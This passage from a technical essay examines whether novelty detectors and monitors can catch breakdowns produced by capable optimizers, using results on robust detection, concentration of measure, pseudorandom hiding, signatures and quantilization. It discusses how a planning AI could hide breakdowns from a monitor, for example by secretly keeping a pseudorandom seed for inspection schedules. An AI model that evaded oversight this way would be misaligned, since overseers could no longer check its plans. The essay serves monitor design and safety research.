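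In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri argue that the results are less pessimistic under a weaker definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, which means that we can say in advance how many examples will be enough for any distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, where the learner always ends up with a good rule but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

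Under the weaker definition, the absence of overlap is still not enough to guarantee a low error, even if the learner may use any rule. If a share α of the test cases is novel, no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pairing. When a tenth of the cases are novel, that bound is 9%, compared with the 10% error from accepting every case.

Learning becomes possible if the designer knows a distance τ such that every novel case lies more than τ from every familiar one. The signal can then accept cases within τ of a training example and flag all others. This rule catches every novel case, however few examples there are, and false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. If the designer also knows a limit on how widely the familiar cases are spread, they can state in advance how many examples are needed, so detection is uniformly learnable.

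Other kinds of knowledge also help, such as a limit on how abruptly one of the two densities can change. Some assumptions are not enough, such as that the familiar region has no dents, meaning any point between two familiar cases is also familiar. Under this assumption, the natural rule is to accept everything inside the polygon that the training examples span. But if nearly all familiar cases lie on the rim of a circle, the polygon touches the rim only at its corners, so almost every new familiar case falls outside it and raises a false alarm.

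The rule based on a gap is an example of a useful fixed signal that need not miss any cases. If all breakdowns lie beyond the gap, the accepted region contains none, so no optimizer, however capable, can find one there.

This requires enough examples that every familiar case lies within τ of at least one of them. Suppose familiar cases fill a range from 0 to 1 in each dimension, τ is 0.1, and the distance between two cases is their largest difference in any dimension. Five well-placed examples cover the whole range in one dimension, but covering it in 100 dimensions takes at least 5^100, or about 10^70. Real data may occupy a much smaller region, which would reduce the number. The assumption of a gap is more worrying, because no gap separates the transplant patient from familiar deaths in the traditional signs, and a designer could not have discovered this from old records.

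### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to defeat the signal. In research on adversarial examples, an attacker makes a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Because robust classifiers have proved hard to build, many researchers turned to detecting tampered inputs instead. This sounds much easier, because a detector only has to flag a tampered input, not label it correctly.

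*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves the claim in its title, at least when computing time is unlimited. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the input. Tramèr shows that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

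The classifier works like this when it receives a possibly altered image x̂:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector accepts an image x and never accepts a wrongly labeled input within ε of x. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label of x̂ is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂. The search always succeeds, because x is such an input. Any input x′ it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x, so the label of x′ is right too. The classifier therefore fails only on images where the detector already fails.

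The argument comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111, and a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proves the converse: a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. The two tasks are therefore equally hard in terms of the data they need, up to a factor of two in distance. If no classifier at all can be robust at some distance, no detector can be robust at twice that distance. Limits that rest on computing time don't carry over, because the search in the second step may take impossibly long.

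Tramèr used the reduction to check published claims for 14 detectors, comparing the classifier each one implied with the best robust classifier then known. In 12 cases, the implied classifier was far better. One detector for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, was claimed to be 75% accurate against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, a size at which the best known classifier had 30% accuracy. Another detector, for altered handwritten digits, was claimed to work against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change could turn one digit into another.

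An inefficient classifier might in principle be more robust than every efficient one, so a detector's claim is not refuted just because it implies an implausibly robust classifier. Tramèr argues that such an inefficient classifier is unlikely, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data, not computing power. Most of the 14 detectors had also been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, none designed with the detector in mind, and other researchers later broke several of them completely.

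The figures that come with proofs fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a provable accuracy of 39% when each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. The best provable detector reached 37% at 8/255, twice the distance.

The reduction removes a reason for optimism, the idea that noticing trouble must be much easier than getting the answer right. It does not show that robust detectors are impossible. People presumably recognise objects in a way that small changes don't upset, so some robust classifiers exist, and therefore some robust detectors do too.

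### Rare errors close to every case

In many high-dimensional spaces, a signal can be wrong very rarely and still have an error close to almost every case, because any set with a modest share of the probability lies near almost everything else. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses it to prove that no classifier with a constant error rate can be robust in such a space. The proof works for any undesired event, so it also applies to accepted breakdowns.

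Consider strings of 10,000 bits, all equally likely, and suppose that 0.1% of them are errors. It doesn't matter which ones. Let f(x) be the smallest number of bits one has to flip to turn the string x into an error, and let a be the average of f over all strings. Flipping one bit changes f by at most 1. For any function with this property, a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality limits how often f falls far below its average:

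Pr[f(x) ≤ a − b] ≤ e^(−2b²/n),

where n is the number of bits. At an error, f is 0, which is a below its average. Setting b = a therefore gives 0.001 ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and solving for a gives

a ≤ √(n · ln(1/0.001) / 2) = √(10,000 × 6.91 / 2) ≈ 186.

The average string is thus within about 186 flips of an error, less than 2% of its bits. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 bits. Mahloujifar and colleagues also use another bound, which implies that at least 99% of strings are within 340 flips of an error.

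For example, suppose the errors are the strings with at least 5,155 ones, which make up about 0.1% of all strings. Random sampling would rarely produce one, but a typical string has about 5,000 ones, so changing about 155 of its zeros to ones turns it into an error.

Lowering the error rate helps little. Cutting it to one error in a million strings raises the bound only from 186 flips to 263. To keep the average string 1,000 flips away from any error, the error rate would have to be below about 1 in 10^87. Similarly, *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) proves that, in spaces of this type, the number of training examples needed to resist every attack that alters a vanishing share of the input grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

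These concentration results apply only to a signal that already accepts some breakdowns, so they can't by themselves establish that every fixed signal must miss some cases. They show that if a signal has a few misses anywhere, almost every case has a miss near it, which matters more for what the optimizer can reach. Even then, a feasible search may not be able to find the nearby miss.

The results also require a concentrated space, such as uniformly random bits, spheres, high-dimensional bell curves or any collection of independent measurements. Photographs are not random bits, so researchers have tried to measure how concentrated they are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reports a large gap, in most settings, between the errors of the best robust models and the minimum error that concentration would make unavoidable, so something else must account for the remaining errors.

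A later estimate for CIFAR-10 widened the gap. An earlier method produced a classifier that small changes could fool on 18.1% of images. According to *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), the figure for the best possible classifier could be as low as 6.3%, so concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' failures on such images. The estimate shows only that such a classifier exists, and it may not be possible to learn it from data.

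*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a small volume of the input space. Natural images plausibly meet this condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. This suggests that the limit in the theorem about random strings applies to some spaces but not all.

### How image detectors fared

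Theory thus allows for detectors of novel images that withstand small changes, but most detectors built by 2022 did not. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested a range of detectors, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and eight other image collections as the novel data. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. Then they let an attacker alter each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%.

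A distance signal on a large modern network scored 0.995 on unaltered images. When both the familiar and the novel images were altered, it scored 0.000, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Every earlier detector in the comparison scored below 0.5 in this test, and the best of those hardened against attack scored 0.415. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a new detector on altered images, which scored 0.693 in the test, down from 0.943 on unaltered images.

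This test is too harsh in one respect for judging a novelty signal that guards against an optimizer. The optimizer chooses the breakdown, but it usually can't control the ordinary cases that the signal's designer used to set the threshold. A fairer comparison alters only the novel images. In that comparison the distance signal, which had been almost perfect, scored 0.495, no better than guessing. Hardening still helped considerably, since the best of the earlier hardened detectors scored 0.648 and the new one 0.862.

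All these scores come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them further. Certified detection avoids this weakness by proving a bound that holds for every change up to a given size. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) built such detectors in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, using a classifier's confidence in its top label as the signal.

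To get an upper bound on the classifier's confidence, the method replaces each pixel value with an interval that contains every value the attacker could give it. It then computes, layer by layer, the smallest and largest output each unit could produce given the intervals in the layer before. Training pushes the resulting bound down for a large collection of unrelated images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a chimpanzee picture shown to classifiers trained to recognize only the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A detector trained on outside images in the ordinary way gave "dog" a confidence of 15%. After a barely visible change to the picture, its confidence rose to 100%. They proved that no change of that size could raise one certified detector's confidence in any class above 22.7%.

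The guarantees vary greatly between tasks. The last column of the table is a score that no attack within the permitted size can lower any further.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Permitted change per pixel | Score, unaltered | Score under attack | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of other classes | 1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
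| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 30% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

The guaranteed score is nearly perfect for telling house numbers from photographs, which is an easy task. When the novel images resemble the familiar ones, the guaranteed score is worse than random guessing, even for changes of only 1%. That is still better than the ordinary detector in the chimpanzee example, which scored 0.110 under attack on the same photographs. Certification also sacrificed almost no accuracy on the familiar images. The certified classifier got 96.3% of the house numbers right, slightly more than one with no defence.

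The first row shows that a fixed signal can be provably robust against an optimizer with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the signal, but only within a small distance of particular test images. The proof does not limit what the optimizer could do by starting from an image outside the test set.

### Whether a planner makes small changes

Unlike the attackers in these experiments, a planner doesn't have to stay close to a given starting point. A guarantee that covers only small changes therefore gives little assurance against a planner, which can make large ones. Failures under small changes carry over more easily, because a planner can make small changes too. If a signal that reads plans has misses close to nearly every sound plan, those misses are also available to the planner.

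The optimizer may gain nothing from these misses, however. An attacker alters pixels because its whole aim is to fool the detector, but a planner that maximises profit gains nothing by adding meaningless symbols to its plan unless they also raise its score. They can raise it when the score comes from a learned model that small changes can also fool, as with the child's runes in Turner and Baker's example. If the score comes from an exact simulation or the real world, meaningless changes should not raise it, and the payoff premise fails for misses of this kind.

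Planners also differ in how finely they control the signal's input. A system that lands an aircraft can't set every pixel in the runway camera's image, but a system that writes out its plans for a monitor to read chooses every word.

The theorems carry over unevenly to written plans. Tramèr's proof requires a measure of distance in which going from one case to another directly is never longer than going through a third. He points out that even some attacks on images lack such a measure, such as those that cover part of a picture with a patch. For written plans, the number of words that differ would meet this requirement. But the proof also assumes that the right label stays the same throughout a small region around each case, and changing a single word can change whether a plan has the patient or the surgeon paid.

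The result of Mahloujifar and colleagues doesn't need that assumption, because they compare the classifier's answer with the truth about the altered case. But their result holds only if the plans come from a concentrated distribution. The words of a sensible plan depend heavily on one another, so the calculation for independent bits doesn't directly apply to them.

The misses that matter most for a planner are probably large changes in the world that leave the signal's readings the same. For example, a heart transplant does not change the readings of a signal based on the traditional signs, so no guarantee about small distances applies to it. Detecting it requires another measurement, such as whether a heart-lung machine is running, and the designer of a fixed signal has to think of that measurement before the optimizer acts.

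## Whether breakdowns can be hidden from any feasible test

Suppose the designer does think of every relevant measurement, so that no breakdown gives exactly the same readings as a sound case. Some test can then separate the two in principle, but it might take longer than the age of the universe to run. Most of the limits discussed so far, including Tramèr's reduction, ignore computing time. Encryption depends on it, because an encrypted message is safe only if trying every key would take an eavesdropper too long. If certain widely believed cryptographic assumptions are true, a process can hide breakdowns in the same way, and it can be much simpler than the tests that fail to find them.

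### One-way functions

A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a practical amount of time. Multiplying large primes therefore seems to be a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Liu and Pass make this precise in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. A function is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it, but no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that flips coins, has more than a negligible chance of reversing it. To reverse the function, an algorithm is given the output for a random input and must find an input that produces that output. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat such algorithms as feasible.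 A chance is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below every inverse power of n, such as 1/n² or 1/n³.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The main candidates rely on factoring, discrete logarithms, and lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A large quantum computer could break the first two. Liu and Pass call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography, because private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible if and only if such functions exist.

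### Strings that pass every feasible test of randomness

Pseudorandom generators also exist if and only if one-way functions do. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no feasible test can tell from a truly random one.

Suppose the seed has 100 bits and the output has 200. There are 2^200 strings of 200 bits, but the generator can produce at most 2^100 of them. A truly random string therefore has at most a 1 in 10^30 chance of being one that the generator can produce. Given enough time, a test could tell the generator's output from truly random strings by running the generator on every seed and looking for a match, but at a billion billion seeds per second, that would take about 40,000 years.

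Two distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if, for every feasible test D that answers 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

is negligible. The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular seed length is safe.

A novelty signal is also a test that answers 0 or 1. Let X be the sound, familiar cases, let Y be some class of breakdowns, and let D answer 1 when the signal raises a flag. If X and Y are indistinguishable, the signal flags both at nearly the same rate, so

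miss rate ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − a negligible amount.

A signal with a false alarm rate of 5% would then miss about 95% of these breakdowns, which is no better than flagging 5% of all cases at random. This applies to density signals, distance signals, ensembles and any other signal a designer could feasibly run.

A pseudorandom string can involve a concept breakdown even though it is not harmful in itself. Suppose a regulator oversees 200 factories and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it gets a surprise inspection this year. A planning system takes over, replaces the coins with a pseudorandom generator and keeps the seed. The schedule passes every feasible test of randomness, but anyone with the seed can predict every visit. The concept of a surprise inspection has broken down, even though coin flips could have produced the same schedule.

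Whether a test can detect a breakdown depends on what it has access to. A monitor with access only to the schedule can't detect the problem, but one with access to the process that generated the schedule might detect that the system used 100 random bits instead of 200.

### A simple generator that no feasible network can detect

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, prove a version of this result for neural networks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into outputs such as images, and a discriminator, which is trained against it to distinguish those outputs from real examples. Many researchers had assumed that a generator must have learned the real distribution if no discriminator of feasible size could distinguish its outputs from real examples.

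The theorem starts from a target distribution that some network of constant depth can produce from uniform random numbers. The target must also be diverse, which means that no distribution concentrated on relatively few points comes close to it. If a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists, then there is another network with these properties:

- It has constant depth and polynomial size.
- Its output distribution is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
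- No discriminator network of polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz constant can tell its outputs from the target by more than a negligible margin. The Lipschitz constant limits how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes.

"Far" here means the distance stays above some fixed positive number as the networks grow. It doesn't mean any single output looks odd.

The proof is simplest when the target is the uniform distribution over strings of d values, each +1 or −1. A generator with an m-bit seed can produce at most 2^m of the 2^d strings. Two different strings are at least 2 apart, so nearly all of the probability has to move by at least 2, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 2(1 − 2^(m−d)). With m = 100 and d = 200, this is almost exactly 2. A circuit of polynomial size can simulate any discriminator of the permitted kind, so a discriminator that could tell the generator's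 output from the target would break the generator's pseudorandomness. For other targets, the generator feeds pseudorandom numbers instead of truly random ones into the network that produces the target.

The theorem needs a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits, however long the seed is. The leading candidate is the cryptographer Oded Goldreich's, which computes each output bit by applying the same small rule to a few seed bits. The positions of those bits are chosen at random once and are public. Chen and colleagues tried it with a five-bit rule that adds the first three bits, adds 1 if the last two are both 1, and outputs 1 if the total is odd. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the total is 2 + 1 = 3, so the output is 1.

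A very small network can apply such a rule. The discriminators can fail even if they are far larger and deeper than the generator, because they would in effect have to work backwards through hundreds of overlapping rules at once. Chen and colleagues explain that an ordinary pseudorandom generator would have given a less interesting theorem. A network that copies an arbitrary circuit can have a Lipschitz constant exponential in the circuit's depth, which would make the generator more powerful than the discriminators it fools.

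Hiding can therefore take less computation than detecting, so a novelty signal isn't guaranteed to be robust even if the detector is more capable than the optimizer. This broadens the original question, which is only about more capable optimizers. The result is also stronger than showing that an optimizer can defeat any fixed signal, because a single generator defeats every feasible discriminator. This includes a discriminator whose designer has read the generator's code, since only the seed is secret.

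Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks to distinguish the five-bit generator's output from random strings, and the networks failed. This is weak evidence by itself, because training may have missed a better discriminator. Stronger evidence comes from earlier proofs that several broad families of algorithms can't break Goldreich's candidate. A proof that covers every feasible algorithm seems a long way off. Chen and colleagues show that even an unconditional proof for quite restricted discriminators, with constant depth and only slightly more units than a fixed multiple of the output length, would imply a breakthrough in the theory of circuits.

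### Why hidden structure is hard to recognise

Pseudorandom strings do have one telltale property, their short descriptions. The 100-bit seed and the generator's short program are enough to specify the 200-bit string above, while hardly any truly random string has a description much shorter than itself. A designer might therefore hope to build a signal that flags anything with a suspiciously short description.

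The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A time-bounded version counts only programs that finish within a polynomial number of steps. Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if this version is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every feasible algorithm gets the answer wrong for at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

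The complexity of nearly every string is easy to estimate closely. For strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a complexity below 990. An algorithm that always outputs 1,000 is therefore off by at most about 10 bits for more than 99.9% of strings. Liu and Pass show that any feasible algorithm that did even slightly better than this kind of guess could break one-way functions. The hard cases are the rare strings that have structure but look random, which a novelty signal would need to catch.

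One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the assumption that complexity is hard to measure. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for a limited time, and outputs ℓ and the program's result. Someone who could reverse this function could measure the complexity of a string z. They would look for an input that produces (1, z), then (2, z), and so on, and the first ℓ that worked would be the length of the shortest program for z. So if measuring complexity is hard, reversing the function is hard too.

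The other half is trickier. An algorithm that always measured complexity correctly could tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, because only the pseudorandom ones would have low complexity. But an algorithm that is right for nearly all strings might be wrong for every pseudorandom one, since those can make up as little as 1 in 10^30 of the total. Liu and Pass solve this by building a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and preserves almost all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are then so common that the algorithm can't be wrong about all of them.

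The theorem concerns uniformly random strings and one very general measure of structure, so it does not show that hidden structure is always undetectable. "Mildly hard" also guarantees only that a test will fail in some small share of cases. A signal designed to detect particular kinds of structure, such as repeated phrases or a known family of frauds, may work well.

A monitor often gets much less computation than the system it screens. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. These models may be contrived. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a chosen amount of computation to solve.

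### Whether an ordinary search would find hidden breakdowns

These theorems show that certain generators and models exist, but their authors built the examples by hand from cryptographic parts. Nobody has shown that ordinary training or planning produces anything similar. Familiar breakdowns can be explained without cryptography. The unsmiling face captioned "happy" is easy to detect once somebody thinks to compare the face with the caption.

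There is also reason to expect that a search for high scores would not favour perfectly hidden breakdowns. The program that scores plans is itself a feasible test. If no feasible test can separate some class of breakdowns from sound plans, almost the same share of each scores above any given threshold. The payoff premise therefore fails, as in the earlier example where breakdowns and sound plans had the same score distribution. The signal doesn't protect against hidden breakdowns, but a wider search doesn't make the optimizer more likely to choose one.

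This argument assumes that the score uses only information and computation that the signal could also have used. The planner in the inspection example might have the seed and estimate how much the factories would save if it warned them. Its score would then depend on the seed, which the signal lacks, and predictable schedules would score higher. The same could happen if the optimizer can run computations that the signal can't, or if it learns from real profits after carrying out its plans. In all these cases, the signal could fail to detect a breakdown that raises the optimizer's score.

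A search would also have to come across the idea of using a pseudorandom generator. Blind sampling seems very unlikely to produce one, and gradual improvement may not help, because half of a working generator might bring no gain. But a planner that knows some cryptography can take one from a standard software library. Cryptographic hiding therefore seems much more likely from an optimizer that understands it is being observed than from one that finds breakdowns by accident while looking for gains. It is a different threat from Goodhart's curse, which doesn't require that understanding.

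### When hardness protects the defender

Computational hardness can also work against the optimizer by making the missed cases infeasible for it to produce. The signature scheme of Garg and colleagues does this for any classification problem in which a classifier is usually right but easy to fool. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of ordinary inputs, but small changes to the inputs could raise its error rate to 90%. With a signature attached to every input, the error rate stays at about 5% against attackers with feasible computing power. Attackers with unlimited computing power can forge the signature and raise the error rate to about 90%, and the signature is short enough that the total change stays small.

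The classifier also needs a public key to check signatures, and the scheme attaches a fresh key to each input. An attacker might try to replace that key with one of its own. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it takes a much larger change than the rules allow.

They also construct a problem with two possible labels in which the classifier must always answer and can't report tampering. Feasible attackers almost never succeed there, while unlimited ones can make the classifier wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

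This kind of protection is possible only if hard computational problems exist. If a classifier resists feasible attackers noticeably better than it resists unlimited ones, and its inputs can be sampled efficiently, then it is also possible to efficiently generate logical formulas that nearly always have a solution, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they have only shown that such problems exist, and that doing the same for practical tasks such as image classification remains open. Hardness also doesn't always help the defender. In earlier work they cite, two of them proved that a feasible attacker can find small changes that fool the classifier when an input's features are independent and distance is the number of altered features. The random bit strings in the earlier example of concentration have independent features, so an attacker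 with ordinary resources can find a miss close to almost every string.

Signatures seem unlikely to protect a signal that screens new plans. In Garg and colleagues' problem, every genuine input arrives with a signature. A newly invented plan has none, so a check for signatures would flag every new plan until someone trusted had approved and signed it. The check would then be a list of approved plans, and whoever signs them would have to recognise breakdowns. Signatures are more useful for showing that a sensor reading or an instruction came from the right source and that nobody altered it on the way.

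Much depends on which side holds a secret. The defender's side holds the signing key in a signature scheme, but the hider holds the seed of a pseudorandom generator, and a system that writes its own plans is well placed to choose that seed. Designers can sometimes prevent this. In the inspection example, the regulator could flip the coins itself and require the planner to use the results.

### How secure the assumptions are

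A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it can, one-way functions don't exist, because a computer can quickly check whether an input produces a given output. If it can't, one-way functions might still not exist, because these problems could all be easy on typical inputs even though some are hard in the worst case. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

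AI did settle a related question in October 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by

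2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, the co-author of the theorem on Kolmogorov complexity, have since found an 18-page elementary proof.

The improvement over exponential time grows very slowly with the number of variables, n. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and still about 0.66n for 10^30 variables. One-way functions only require that no polynomial-time algorithm reverse them, and this running time is far from polynomial. The algorithm also doesn't extend to every problem with quickly checkable solutions, because translating many of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

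The refutation does affect local pseudorandom generators. Each output bit depends on only k seed bits, so recovering the seed is a version of the same problem with k variables per condition and one variable per seed bit. OpenAI's algorithm covers every fixed k, so recovering a seed can't require fully exponential time, though it may still take far longer than polynomial time. Chen and colleagues only need this weaker property, so their theorem is unaffected.

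Garg and colleagues need signatures much shorter than the input, which they say designers can build from exponentially hard one-way functions. The refutation makes exponential hardness less certain for some functions. But slightly weaker hardness, such as 2^(k^0.9) steps for a key of k bits, would also allow short enough signatures.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. For lattices of any fixed rank, its running time grows roughly like n^(log n), far slower than exponential growth. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that if the result was correct, two families of structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*,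 Aaronson adds that the running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend on whether someone can reduce that growth. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that the algorithm had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in two encryption standards.

The attack is not practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it gains an advantage only for structures far larger than those in the standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, using the attack on current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, but the group expects improvements. Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers and no better quantum attack on unstructured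 lattices. CIRG judged that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

None of the theorems about hiding assumes that lattice problems are hard. Lattices are one possible source of one-way functions, and Goldreich's local generator doesn't use them.

| Result | What it assumes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: a simple generator that feasible networks can't detect | Local pseudorandom generators | Unrefuted, but recovering a seed takes less than fully exponential time |
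| Liu and Pass: complexity is mildly hard to compute exactly if one-way functions exist | Nothing | Proved |
| Ball and colleagues: filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Unrefuted, but the original puzzle fails if factoring is easy |
| Garg and colleagues: classifiers protected by signatures | One-way functions hard enough to give short signatures | Unrefuted, but exponential hardness is less certain for some functions |

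*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, led the US National Security Agency to call for a faster move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Outsiders can't yet tell which assumptions those advances affect.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that those foundations are holding. She thinks attacks found by AI help cryptographers choose better systems and larger safety margins. She also writes that US authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat in the undisclosed findings (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She has a stake in the answer because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and co-wrote Ball and colleagues' theorem.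 Her reading of the lattice results still agrees with Ryan's and CIRG's.

The events of 2026 are much stronger evidence against particular candidates than against the existence of one-way functions, because only one candidate has to survive for such functions to exist, and researchers have proposed many. Still, theorists had built a large body of work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis before it fell, which is a reason to be somewhat less confident in every unproved claim of hardness.

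### If one-way functions did not exist

Without one-way functions, nobody could hide breakdowns with a pseudorandom generator, and in some settings a designer could use a general method to build a detector. Suppose the designer has one efficient program that generates sound cases and another that generates breakdowns, and no case can come from both. The designer writes a third program that flips a coin, runs the first on heads and the second on tails, and outputs the resulting case.

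This third program maps random bits, including the coin flip, to cases. If no function is one-way, some feasible algorithm can reverse this mapping for nearly all outputs, at least for infinitely many input sizes. Given a case, the algorithm finds random bits, including a coin flip, that would have produced it. Since no case can come from both programs, the coin flip shows whether the case is a breakdown. The algorithm is therefore a novelty signal with few misses and few false alarms.

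The construction needs a program that generates the relevant breakdowns. A designer worried about an unfamiliar optimizer doesn't have one, so a robust fixed signal wouldn't be guaranteed even if one-way functions didn't exist. Monitors would gain another powerful tool, though, because universal extrapolation would be feasible. Liu and Pass cite a result by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin that it is infeasible if and only if one-way functions exist. With it, a monitor that knew how a system generates its plans could read the first half of a plan and sample realistic ways for the system to finish it.

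Without one-way functions, defenders would lose digital signatures, and with them the protection that Garg and colleagues describe. They might hope to fall back on weaker cryptography, in which breaking a scheme takes, say, the square of the time needed to use it. One proposed basis for such schemes is the difficulty of finding k numbers in a random list that add up to zero. But Alman, Huang and Yeo found in 2025 that if one-way functions don't exist, the standard hypothesis about how hard that problem is must also be false. *Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography (and How We Might Fix It)* (Nogler, Sheffield and Xi, 2026) discusses this obstacle. Neither defenders nor hiders could then rely on that hypothesis.

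Breakdowns whose readings exactly match those of sound cases, like the heart transplant, would remain undetectable with any amount of computation.

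## Limiting how hard the optimizer searches

Even when no feasible test can detect a breakdown, designers can weaken the reach premise by restricting the search without changing the signal. Several kinds of restriction have guarantees that hold even if every breakdown scores higher than every sound plan.

The guarantees start from a base distribution, meaning the distribution of plans before any optimization. These plans could be ones a language model writes when nothing selects among them, or ones a person would come up with. Let *a* be the probability that a plan from the base distribution is an accepted breakdown. In the examples below, *a* is one in a million unless stated otherwise.

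### Three bounds

The simplest restriction is on the number of plans. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N plans independently from the base distribution and carries out the highest-scoring one that the signal accepts. It can return an accepted breakdown only if it draws at least one. The chance of drawing none is (1 − a)^N, so

risk ≤ 1 − (1 − a)^N ≤ Na.

Picking the best of 1,000 plans therefore has a risk of at most 0.1%. With a million plans the bound rises to 63%, the same as in the earlier example with 10,000 plans, where *a* was 1 in 10,000.

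Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different restriction. Taylor's quantilizer ranks plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Suppose flagged plans rank last. The chance that a plan from the base distribution is both in the top fraction and an accepted breakdown is at most *a*. Choosing only from the top fraction divides this chance by q, so

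risk ≤ a/q.

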